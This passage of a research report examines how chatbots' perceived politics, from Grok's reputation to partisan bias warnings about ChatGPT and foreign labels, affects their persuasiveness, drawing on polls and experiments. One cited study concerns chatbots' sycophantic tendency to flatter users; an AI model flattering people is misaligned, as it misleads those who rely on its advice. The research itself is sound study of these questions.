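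Despite this history, Grok-4 and four rival models all reached the same conclusion on nine of ten statements in a test reported by Dolan. Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia ran the test to see whether Grok would give the right-wing answers its history suggests. The statements came in incompatible pairs, such as that the Earth is 6,000 years old and that it is about 4.5 billion years old. Each model could argue from evidence that a statement was true, argue that it was false, or decline to take a position. Grok's answers supported the view that human emissions are warming the planet and the statement that Trump is a "chronic liar". The models split only over how quickly life is likely to arise on Earth-like planets, a question scientists haven't settled.

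Most of these statements concern facts, and Rayner instructed each model to act as an "evidence-focused assistant". The test therefore can't show how Grok handles a dispute about values, such as the death penalty. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall covered such disputes, and their respondents placed Grok's unlabelled answers furthest to the left.

Grok's conservative reputation has some basis. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok changed noticeably over time. Grok also gave more right-leaning answers than any other chatbot in the Washington Post's test, but it still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions*. On that evidence, users are right to think Grok is more conservative than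 ChatGPT but wrong to think it is conservative overall. The mismatch between reputation and output was larger for Gab's Arya, which The Decoder reports gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

Dolan mentions one possible explanation, from Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart. Companies train models to avoid harm, promote fairness and stick to the evidence, and Hagendorff argues that these aims overlap with progressive morality. If he is right, an owner who wants a conservative chatbot will find it easier to advertise the model as conservative than to make its answers conservative.

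### Donations and the QuitGPT boycott

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given money to both parties, so critics can link him to either one by mentioning only some of his donations. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Democrats saw a warning with a picture of Altman and Trump, while Republicans saw one with a picture of Altman and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The warnings made both groups more likely to call ChatGPT biased against their party.

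News coverage can unintentionally link an AI company to a political party. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. The article's photograph showed Sam Altman of OpenAI sitting beside Trump.

By February 2026 left-wing organizers were urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions in a boycott called QuitGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison link the boycott to the growing campaign donations of AI companies and their executives. In March protesters put up a display in front of the Capitol against OpenAI's decision on working with the Pentagon. The display is pictured in the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026).

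Both sides were attacking OpenAI at once. Conservatives objected to ChatGPT's answers, while the boycotters objected to how the company used money and influence, so neither complaint is evidence against the other.

It is hard to tell how many people left ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. But Pew did its interviews in the second half of February, when the boycott had barely started.

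### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's politics became a public matter through a dispute over a military contract. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to grant the military broader access to its Claude models or lose $200 million of work, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using the models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

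In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

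This gave people a reason to associate Anthropic with one side, although none of it concerned Claude's answers to political questions. Two surveys show how much opinion differed by party. Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults on 25 February for ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. The first three rows below come from Morning Consult and the last from Change Research.

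| Position favourable to the company | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products can be used | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach (asked of people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | 18 |
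| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth | 78% | 14% | 64 |

Republicans and Democrats disagreed only mildly about whether companies should set limits, but they were very far apart when asked to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, a member of Trump's cabinet. Some of the difference could be due to the different samples, or to the two weeks between the surveys, during which the Pentagon carried out its threat. But 65% of Republicans had accepted the principle, and it seems unlikely that events alone brought support down to 14%. Many of them probably took Hegseth's name as a sign of which side their party was on.

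When Morning Consult interviewed adults, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. A reputation based on the dispute would at first have existed mainly among people who follow the news.

### What the polls show by party

*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Gottfried et al., Pew Research Center, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. It found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly", whereas two years earlier the parties had not meaningfully differed. The share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61%, while the share of Democrats who lacked it rose by 20 points to 74%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably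 explains most of the change in views of the government and may explain part of the change in views of the companies.

The best source on the reputations of individual companies is the Axios Harris Poll 100, in which people rate companies they know on six dimensions of reputation. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and Axios (2026) reports that the gap is now 12 points. Anthropic's gap is one point. Overall, Anthropic ranks 15th of the 100 companies and OpenAI 68th. According to The Harris Poll, technology companies had better reputations among Democrats in the 2010s.

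Anthropic's narrow gap may already be out of date. Harris did these interviews between 13 February and 3 March 2026, before or just as the company's dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis. Also, only about 325 people rated each company, perhaps 100 to 150 from each party. With samples this small, a 12-point gap is probably real, but when the measured gap is one point, the true gap could easily be several points in either direction.

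OpenAI scores better with Republicans than with Democrats, even though its models had the strongest perceived left lean in the first blinded survey. The company's reputation evidently depends on much besides the politics of its product. Harris attributes Democrats' doubts largely to worries about jobs, economic disruption and concentrated power, and Republicans' trust partly to the Trump administration's embrace of AI. A Republican might admire OpenAI as a successful American business and still expect ChatGPT to give her a liberal answer about immigration. A poll about the company wouldn't show which opinion she'd rely on when judging an argument about rent control.

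Many people don't know the companies well enough to hold either opinion. In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey asked 2,187 registered voters which companies they had heard of (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, 2026). Of these voters, 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to know of Anthropic. Chatbots can be better known than their makers. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT, and 51% each of Claude and Grok. Verasight listed Musk's name next to Grok's, which may have helped some respondents recognize it. Grok's reputation seems to depend much more on Musk than on xAI, which most voters had not heard of.

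Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) listed six AI companies, most of them alongside their products, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most respondents had little to say because they couldn't tell the companies apart.

Polls about using chatbots show smaller party differences. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15% of people voting for Democrats and 17% of people voting for Republicans said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. In Pew's survey, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots at all. The Caucus AI survey also asked whether "answers from AI tools" or information from the candidates themselves was more accurate about candidates. Of the respondents, 36% chose the candidates, 14% chose AI tools, and 36% thought neither was accurate.

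*The Politics of AI*, which draws on Gallup's Workforce Panel, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for education, so it doesn't look like a political boycott by Republicans.

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust to handle AI. Republicans were slightly ahead in the September poll that Rothschild reported, but Democrats were slightly ahead in a survey from early October, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Americans overall, who split 46% to 45%. In an AP-NORC poll the same month, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

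Pollsters rarely ask whether a named chatbot leans left or right. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group, so a respondent who likes Musk and dislikes Altman had to give one answer for both. DiGiuseppe and Robison did ask about ChatGPT's bias. Most participants who had seen no warning held no strong opinion, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. These answers don't measure reputation alone, because participants gave them just after ChatGPT had argued against one of their beliefs for three rounds.

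## The case that perceived politics weakens what a model says

Most people had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics in the winter of 2025–26, so DiGiuseppe and Robison could give them one and see how it affected the persuasiveness of the chatbot's arguments. They tested the idea that people treat a chatbot like any other partisan speaker. Someone talking to ChatGPT about trade deficits can't check most of its claims during the conversation, so she relies partly on what she knows about the source. If she thinks it favours the party she opposes, she will expect it to choose facts that help that party and will believe less of what it writes, even if the words are the same as they would have been without that reputation.

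A human speaker's perceived politics does seem to weaken what they say. In *Partisans Are More Likely to Entrench Their Beliefs in Misinformation*, a preprint described by Nieman Lab, Diego Reinero, Elizabeth Harris and colleagues studied partisans who had a false claim corrected by someone else. Co-author Annie Duke writes that corrections from members of the other party were 52% more likely to backfire, and that corrections from a person's own party worked best. Corrections from the other party were not useless, though, and on average people still changed their beliefs when someone corrected them.

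A chatbot doesn't vote or belong to a party, and people might see it as a reference work. Experiments can test whether they discount what it says the way they discount what a human partisan says.

### The ChatGPT experiment

DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited Americans through Prolific, an online survey panel, between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. They wanted people who disagreed with the consensus among academic economists on at least one of six points, and 93% of the initial pool of 2,414 did. These are the six beliefs that they counted as misconceptions:

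- The federal government should cut spending when money is short, as a household would.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

They chose the topics so that the economists' view would not always favour the same party. For example, the chatbot would argue against a claim that Republican politicians often make about tax cuts, but also against rent control, which is more popular with Democrats.

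Participants first chose between the misconception and the economists' opposing statement, then rated their agreement with their choice from 0 ("none at all") to 4 ("a great deal"). Anyone who agreed at least moderately with a misconception could discuss it with ChatGPT. If a participant held several, the survey picked one at random. After the conversation, participants answered both questions again, and those who had switched to the economists' statement scored 0.

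The final sample had 2,144 people, all of whom knew they would be talking to ChatGPT. The model was GPT-4.1, which lacks the extended reasoning of newer systems. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed it to persuade the user to adopt the economists' view, using whatever arguments, tone and style would work best, but not to fabricate evidence. The conversation ended after three messages from each side.

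Just before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random. The control group saw only a request to click when a button appeared.

A second group read an *undirected* message, which mentioned bias without linking it to a party. It said that developers train models on diverse data and use techniques to reduce bias, but that no system can be perfectly neutral. It advised people to treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth" on complex or contested issues.

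A third group read the light partisan warning. Republicans read that the training data included a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, and that this "liberal skew" could lead to "subtle biases against conservative positions". Democrats read the reverse, with a right-wing skew that came from cable news, X and conservative websites. Independents had to say which party they felt closer to, and got the warning for that party.

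The fourth group saw the strong warning, which repeated most of this in firmer language and added the politics of OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that Sam Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticized the Democratic Party. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements and real photographs about Altman, but they showed each party's supporters only the ones that would worry them.

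ChatGPT was persuasive in every group for which the average change is known. In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on the 0–4 scale. It fell by 0.93 points after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one. The discount is the share of the control group's change that the warning removed:

light warning: 1 − 0.93/1.20 ≈ 0.23

strong warning: 1 − 0.86/1.20 ≈ 0.28.

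The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in ChatGPT's persuasive effect is 16% to 40% for the strong warning and 9% to 35% for the light one. Both warnings therefore probably reduced the effect, but most of it would remain even at the upper end of either interval.

The warning also reduced the number of people who changed their minds completely. DiGiuseppe and Robison counted a full reversal if someone ended up either not agreeing with the misconception at all or siding with the economists. In the control group, 34.4% did so, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strong warning. That is about 12 fewer reversals per hundred conversations, a relative drop of 36%. The relative drop may be larger than 28% because a reversal is all or nothing. Someone who moves from 3 to 1 instead of from 3 to 0 has moved only a third less but no longer counts as a reversal.

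The control group also knew that it was talking to ChatGPT, so these figures measure only how much the warning added to any discount people already applied because of the name. A Republican in the control group who had heard about "woke AI" may have discounted the arguments without a warning. The measured discount might have been larger if the control group had seen the same arguments with no name attached, particularly for people who already thought ChatGPT was biased against them.

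### Does the warning need to name a party?

Telling people only that AI can be biased didn't make ChatGPT noticeably less convincing. People who read this undirected message ended up 0.03 points closer to the misconception than the control group, after adjusting for the topic and their initial belief. Warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their side did make it less convincing, and the corresponding figures were 0.27 points for the light warning and 0.34 for the strong one.

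The difference in effect between the undirected message and the partisan warnings could come partly from how alarming they were. The undirected message was much more reassuring because it described diverse data and companies' efforts to reduce bias, while the partisan warnings described a specific fault. The estimate for the undirected message is also too imprecise to rule out a loss of about 0.2 points, a sixth of the control group's change.

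Other experiments suggest that a warning can make a chatbot less persuasive without naming a party, if it gives people a reason for suspicion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale after a conversation with an unlabelled chatbot, and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI. Almost everyone remembered the label, so inattention can't explain why it made no difference. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade did reduce its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning before a persuasive conversation. In one of its studies, some participants also received information about the chatbot's specific motives. The paper concludes that the intervention offers some protection.

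People have some idea which of a source's claims to doubt if they know that it is meant to change their minds or that it favours the other party, but not if they know only that it is a machine. A partisan warning may simply be an especially effective way of attributing a motive to a chatbot.

The light warning blamed only training data and never mentioned Altman, yet it caused most of the loss in persuasion. The two partisan warnings differed by 0.07 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The Altman material added little, if anything, which suggests that a company can lose persuasive power over an alleged bias in its data even if nobody attacks its executives. But the experiment never tested the Altman material alone, and it might have been just as effective on its own.

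### Did partisans react more?

The warning's estimated effect was somewhat larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). Republicans were already more suspicious of ChatGPT's politics. They could have reacted less to the warning because they had already heard the accusation, or more because it confirmed what they believed.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less hostility towards the other party. The effect also didn't depend on how much people trusted AI beforehand or how much they thought they knew about the topic. It was clear for four of the six topics and almost absent for the other two, but with so few people per topic, the variation could be chance.

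These null results are weaker evidence than the main finding. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose the sample size to detect an average effect, and comparing two halves of a sample roughly doubles the margin of error. The experiment could therefore reliably detect a difference between strong and weak partisans only if it was about as large as the entire average effect. Strong partisans could well react 50% more than weak ones without the difference showing up in this experiment. Still, the discount seems unlikely to come entirely from one party or from a small group of zealots.

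The warning also made people less persuadable whether or not their misconception matched their party's position. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left, then see it argue against rent control, as most Republican politicians would. If she judged the argument by its politics, the warning should have made no difference or even helped, since a supposedly liberal chatbot was conceding a point to conservatives. But people in her position still resisted more after the warning, so they seem to have reacted to the chatbot's perceived politics rather than the argument's.

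This kind of mismatch may itself reduce trust. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gave chatbots an in-party or out-party identity and varied whether they agreed with the user. People trusted AI less when the chatbot's position clashed with its supposed party than when an in-party chatbot agreed with them. A Republican who hears a "liberal" chatbot attack rent control might be more puzzled than reassured. However, the trust analysis was exploratory, and it compared the mismatched chatbots with an especially agreeable one.

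### Trust in chatbots barely fell

The strong warning changed how people answered several other questions after the conversation. The table gives each change relative to the control group in standard deviations, so that changes can be compared across questions. A change of 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Outcome | Effect of the strong warning |
|---|---|
| How persuasive people found ChatGPT's arguments | −0.31 |
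| Support for politicians using AI to learn about policy | −0.24 |
| Movement towards the economists' view | −0.22 |
| Willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again | −0.20 |
| General trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information | −0.10 |

General trust fell by less than half as much as persuasion. This may be partly because the trust question asked about chatbots like ChatGPT and "topics you care about". A person can conclude that ChatGPT is unreliable on tax policy and still trust it, or another chatbot, about car repairs. Most people had also formed their opinion of chatbots by using them, and one screen of text is little evidence compared with months of experience.

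A national poll that asked only about general trust could therefore miss most of the discount people apply to chatbots they see as politically slanted. It could show steady trust in chatbots while members of one party increasingly ignored them on political questions. Trust can also fall without much change in influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that non-partisan warnings about a chatbot's tendency to flatter users lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had limited effect on whether people followed its advice.

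### Ignoring the chatbot or arguing with it

A partisan label could reduce belief in at least two ways. The reader may save effort by deciding that the source is biased, paying little attention and giving the arguments little weight. Or the label may make her aware that the other side is challenging her, so that she looks for reasons why the challenge must be wrong, which is the most active form of motivated reasoning. Both would lower the belief-change score, but they should produce different conversations.

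DiGiuseppe and Robison therefore analysed what people typed, using three measures planned in advance: how much people wrote, how dismissive they were and how much they argued. If people were saving effort, the warned groups should have written less. If they were defending themselves, they should have dismissed the chatbot's evidence or argued against it.

Argumentativeness is harder to measure than word count. The researchers showed GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, two conversations at a time and asked in which one the human was more argumentative, rather than asking for a score on a fixed scale. They paired each transcript with 15 others at random, so each appeared in about 30 comparisons, out of more than 30,000 in total. They did the same for dismissiveness.

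To turn these comparisons into scores, they used a Bradley–Terry model, a method that can also rank chess players from the results of their games. Each transcript *i* gets a score θᵢ, and the probability that it "beats" transcript *j* is

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

If two transcripts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen as the more argumentative. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to about 73%. The method finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons, and the researchers accounted for the uncertainty in those scores when they compared the warnings.

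People who had seen the strong warning wrote and argued more than the control group, and showed little sign of disengaging or becoming more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison conclude that this fits motivated reasoning better than low-effort dismissal. People seem to have treated the supposedly hostile chatbot as an opponent to argue with.

The longer replies are fairly good evidence against low-effort dismissal, because someone who had decided that nothing ChatGPT wrote was worth considering would be unlikely to write more to it. A reader might have made up their mind at the first screen and argued for the sake of it, but that takes more effort than the theory predicts.

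The evidence for motivated reasoning is weaker, because careful people argue too. GPT-5 mini was instructed to classify users as argumentative if they challenged the assistant, disputed its claims, demanded justification or advanced counterarguments. A juror who learns that a witness has a stake in the case might do much the same to find out the truth. Testing whether warned users challenged weak arguments more than strong ones would help separate the two motives. If they challenged both equally, motivated reasoning would be the better explanation. If party loyalty drove the resistance, the strongest partisans should also have resisted most. The data show no clear sign of that, although the test could easily have missed it.

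The direction of cause and effect is uncertain as well. DiGiuseppe and Robison treat arguing as a way of resisting persuasion, but people also keep arguing because they remain unpersuaded. The warning might have made ChatGPT's first message less believable, and participants might then have written longer and more combative replies because they were unconvinced.

Arguing can also change what the chatbot writes. The warnings couldn't have affected GPT-4.1's first message, which was based only on the topic and the participant's answer, but its second and third messages responded to what the participant had typed. A suspicious user who raised objections got replies to them, while a more receptive user may have got new arguments for the economists' position. Some of the 28% might therefore come from differences in the text. The experiment measures the full effect of a warning on a conversation,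 which is what matters to someone using a chatbot, but it doesn't isolate how much less a warning makes people believe the same text.

### Reputations people already have

A warning shown immediately before a conversation is hard to miss, and between 76% and 80% of participants could later say correctly which bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned. Outside an experiment, someone's idea of ChatGPT's politics may come from a half-remembered headline, and they may not think of it at all while asking about tariffs.

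Goel, Bergeron, Lee-Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Influence?*, studied impressions that people already had. They recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The treatment groups had up to five rounds of conversation with ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to ChatGPT, some to an expert, and some to another survey respondent who disagreed with them. In all three groups people became less certain of their belief, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative.

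In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel and colleagues (2025) also measured how objective and knowledgeable people thought AI was. If a chatbot's influence depends on its reputation for neutrality, people who saw AI as objective should have changed their minds more than those who didn't, but there was no sign of this. The researchers see little evidence in the results that ChatGPT persuades people because of who or what they think it is.

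This finding may not conflict with the 28% discount, because the two studies handled neutrality differently. Goel and colleagues recorded participants' existing beliefs, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison changed beliefs through random assignment. People who think AI is objective differ from people who don't in many other ways. Suppose they are also more confident in their own political views, and that confident people are harder to persuade. Their confidence could then offset the effect of perceived objectivity, making it seem irrelevant even if it mattered. Random assignment avoids this problem. Whether people consider AI objective in general is also a different question from whether they believe ChatGPT favours their political opponents.

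The three labels were assigned at random, and the comparison gives some support to the idea that a label matters. The same model persuaded people more when they thought it was a human expert, but it was no more persuasive when labeled ChatGPT than when labeled a fellow respondent. The result shows that people's beliefs about the speaker can change how much a chatbot persuades them, but it doesn't show a partisan discount, because expertise is about competence rather than party. Goel warns that the effect of AI messages could weaken if trust in AI declines within particular groups, as has happened to human experts in polarized settings.

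### Grok's name on a fact-check

Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, can tag an AI account under a post and ask it whether the post is true. Two such accounts are Perplexity, run by the AI search company of that name, and Musk's own Grok. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected every English-language request of this kind between February and September 2025, 1,671,841 in all. Fact-checks made up 7.6% of people's interactions with the two accounts and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that the question in the paper's title was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the site.

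In a thread about the paper, Rand reports that the models people used differed by party. Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. He sees this as the first sign of "different political tribes, different AI referees", a pattern familiar from newspapers and television.

Grok and Perplexity were about equally good at fact-checking. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, a difference that means very little in a sample that small. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. When Grok and Perplexity had both rated the same post, they agreed on 52.6% of posts, and on 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other false. Both were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning user, even though Republican voters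 preferred Grok.

Partisan sorting between the models is, by itself, weak evidence that people discount a model's answers because of its perceived politics. A Republican may use Grok because she likes Musk, because it is more prominent on X, or because she saw a friend use it, and she might believe Perplexity just as readily if she asked it. Renault and colleagues tested the effect of the model's name separately, in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans who saw fact-checks from the two models.

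Overall, the fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. Trust in Grok was also highly polarized. Given who uses and owns Grok, the most likely explanation is that knowing a fact-check came from Grok led Republicans to give it more weight, Democrats to give it less, or both.

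This is closer to everyday life than the ChatGPT experiment, because nobody had to explain Grok's politics to the participants. The name alone was enough to remind them of a reputation they had learned about elsewhere. That reputation didn't need to match the text, since readers who couldn't see Grok's name had found its answers left-leaning.

An average can hide a split by party. Suppose an unlabelled fact-check moves everyone's belief by 10 points, and naming Grok as the source raises this to 12 for Republicans and lowers it to 8 for Democrats. With equal numbers of each, the average is still 10, and a researcher who ignored party would conclude that the name made no difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison avoided this problem by warning everyone that ChatGPT favoured the other party. As a result, they can't say whether people would have found ChatGPT more persuasive if they had read that it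 favoured their own.

The Perplexity results limit how far one can generalize from the Grok result. Democrats used Perplexity more, but its name didn't divide people's responses. Perhaps a reputation has to be as well known as Musk's before it affects belief. Most AI companies are much less well known than he is, so the Grok result may be peculiar to a chatbot with a famous and divisive owner, or it may be an early example of what happens to a politicized model.

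### Longer use and competing arguments

DiGiuseppe and Robison note that their evidence comes from a short, one-off interaction with a single family of models, in an online sample from one country. They measured beliefs within minutes of the warning, when its influence was probably near its peak. After a few weeks, people might remember that rent control can discourage building but forget what they had read about ChatGPT's training data, and the warning's effect would shrink. The effect would grow if friends and politicians kept repeating the accusation, or if suspicious users stopped consulting the chatbot at all. Participants became less willing to use ChatGPT for this purpose again, which suggests that some might stop. A study that requires everyone to finish the conversation would not capture that loss.

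Participants who read about a chatbot's bias in a survey and then talked to that chatbot could also guess that the researchers wanted to see whether they would resist, and some may have resisted for that reason. The group with the undirected message is a partial check on this, since those participants also read about bias just before the conversation and hardly resisted at all. But a participant eager to please the researchers would have a clearer idea of what they expected after reading a paragraph about liberal skew.

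Not every experiment has found that perceived politics weakens what a model says. Liu and colleagues found no such effect when they gave a chatbot a foreign label. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found that people mostly followed fact-checks from chatbots whose political leanings opposed their own.

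In the ChatGPT experiment, GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view, and participants who wanted to resist had to think of objections themselves. The warning led them to do this more, and they were less persuaded. If a second chatbot argued the opposite case, it would supply the objections. Suspicious readers could then dismiss the chatbot they distrust with very little effort, which might make the warning's effect larger. The effect might also be smaller, because readers who can compare two arguments have less need to judge either one by its source.

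## The case that people follow the answer anyway

People may distrust a chatbot's politics and still change their minds when it argues with them. On this view, distrust is mostly an opinion about the source, and people form their beliefs from what they read. A Democrat might say in a survey that a chatbot favors Republicans. If the chatbot then points out a clause she hadn't heard of in a trade agreement she supports, she still has to decide what to make of the clause.

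People can follow a chatbot's answer despite its perceived slant without being gullible. A reader can judge whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given even if she dislikes the source. She may also assume that a slanted source is more likely to leave things out than to make them up. If this view is right, labeling a chatbot as slanted should lower people's ratings of it without reducing its influence much, and users who notice a slant should change their opinions about as much as users who don't.

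Martel and Rand reported in 2024 that warning labels from human fact-checkers work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. He et al. cite this result and ask whether the same holds for chatbots with a political slant.

### One chatbot, two nationalities

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether a label changes a chatbot's influence when the chatbot stays the same. They recruited Americans in proportion to the population's age, sex and ethnicity, and included 403 people in the final analysis. Each person rated a statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree) in steps of 20, with no neutral option. Some rated a political statement, that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, and the others rated a non-political one, that social media makes people stupid.

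Participants then read about a new language model, which was called DiscoveryAI and came from an American company for some, and was called ZhengheAI and came from a Chinese company for others. The descriptions were otherwise the same, and presented the model as a triumph of American or Chinese innovation. Everyone actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to move each participant towards the opposite end of the scale. The conversation lasted three rounds, and participants had to write at least ten words in each.

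Liu and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that 100 always meant full agreement with the chatbot, which let them combine people who had started on opposite sides. The average rose from 25.4 before the conversation to 35.8 after it, a change of 0.59 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider medium-sized. The chatbot's supposed nationality made no significant difference to this change (p = 0.30). Inattention can't explain the lack of a significant difference, because the researchers had excluded 40 people who failed a check on whether they remembered the model's name and country.

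The label did affect one kind of trust. Before the conversation, participants answered eleven questions about the model they had just read about, some measuring human-like trust (in its intentions and integrity) and others measuring functionality trust (in its competence). Human-like trust was 0.26 standard deviations lower for the Chinese model, but functionality trust was about the same for both models. After the conversation, participants' ratings of the two models' objectivity didn't differ significantly.

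Participants doubted the Chinese model's intentions but still moved towards its position. Liu and colleagues suggest that people approach AI mainly as a tool, in which case confidence that it works may matter more than doubts about its motives.

### How much the null result rules out

A non-significant result doesn't show that a label has no effect, because a small or noisy study can miss a real one. Liu and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen limit. They set the limit at 0.28 standard deviations in either direction, the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, and the data ruled out anything larger (p = 0.037).

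That limit is fairly wide, at about five points on the 100-point scale, or half of the average change. The test therefore rules out the label halving the chatbot's influence, but it can't rule out a 28% loss, which DiGiuseppe and Robison found with their strong partisan warning.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor of 12, which means that their results were 12 times as probable if the label had no effect as they were if it had one. For the surveillance topic alone, where suspicion of a Chinese model would make the most sense, the value was only 3.5. Their method also allows for the label's effect, if there is one, to be quite large, so it tends to favour "no effect" over a small effect.

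As a second measure, GPT-5.5 scored each of the 1,209 messages participants wrote for agreement with the assigned statement, without being told which label the participant had seen. Participants moved an average of about nine points towards the chatbot's position per round, and the estimated difference between the labels was almost exactly zero. This result also passed an equivalence test with a narrower limit of 0.20 standard deviations. Explicit concessions roughly tripled after the first round, whichever nationality participants had read about. Only ten messages disparaged the AI or its origin, six in conversations with the "Chinese" model and four with the "American" one.

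A model can only imperfectly judge people's beliefs from a transcript, and the movement it measured was only modestly related to the change people reported. On surveillance, participants' messages moved towards the chatbot's position by about 7 points a round, compared with 11.5 on social media. Yet in the ratings afterwards, the two groups had changed their minds by similar amounts. People may keep defending their position in a political argument while their opinion is shifting.

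Liu and colleagues also looked at *collective narcissism*, an inflated and defensive pride in one's own group, in this case the nation. People with a lot of it changed their minds less than others did, but this was equally true whether the chatbot was labeled Chinese or American, so they seem to resist persuasion in general rather than Chinese chatbots in particular.

In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" model, those with more human-like trust in it changed their views less. They speculate that a person who believes a foreign AI has sincere intentions may start to wonder whose interests it serves. They found this pattern in only one of four groups, after their planned explanation had failed, so it could easily be chance.

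The experiment is better evidence about unfamiliar brands than about familiar ones, since nobody could have had an opinion of DiscoveryAI or ZhengheAI beforehand. The topics also didn't set American interests against Chinese ones. Participants might have resisted a Chinese chatbot more if it had argued for China's position on Taiwan.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers

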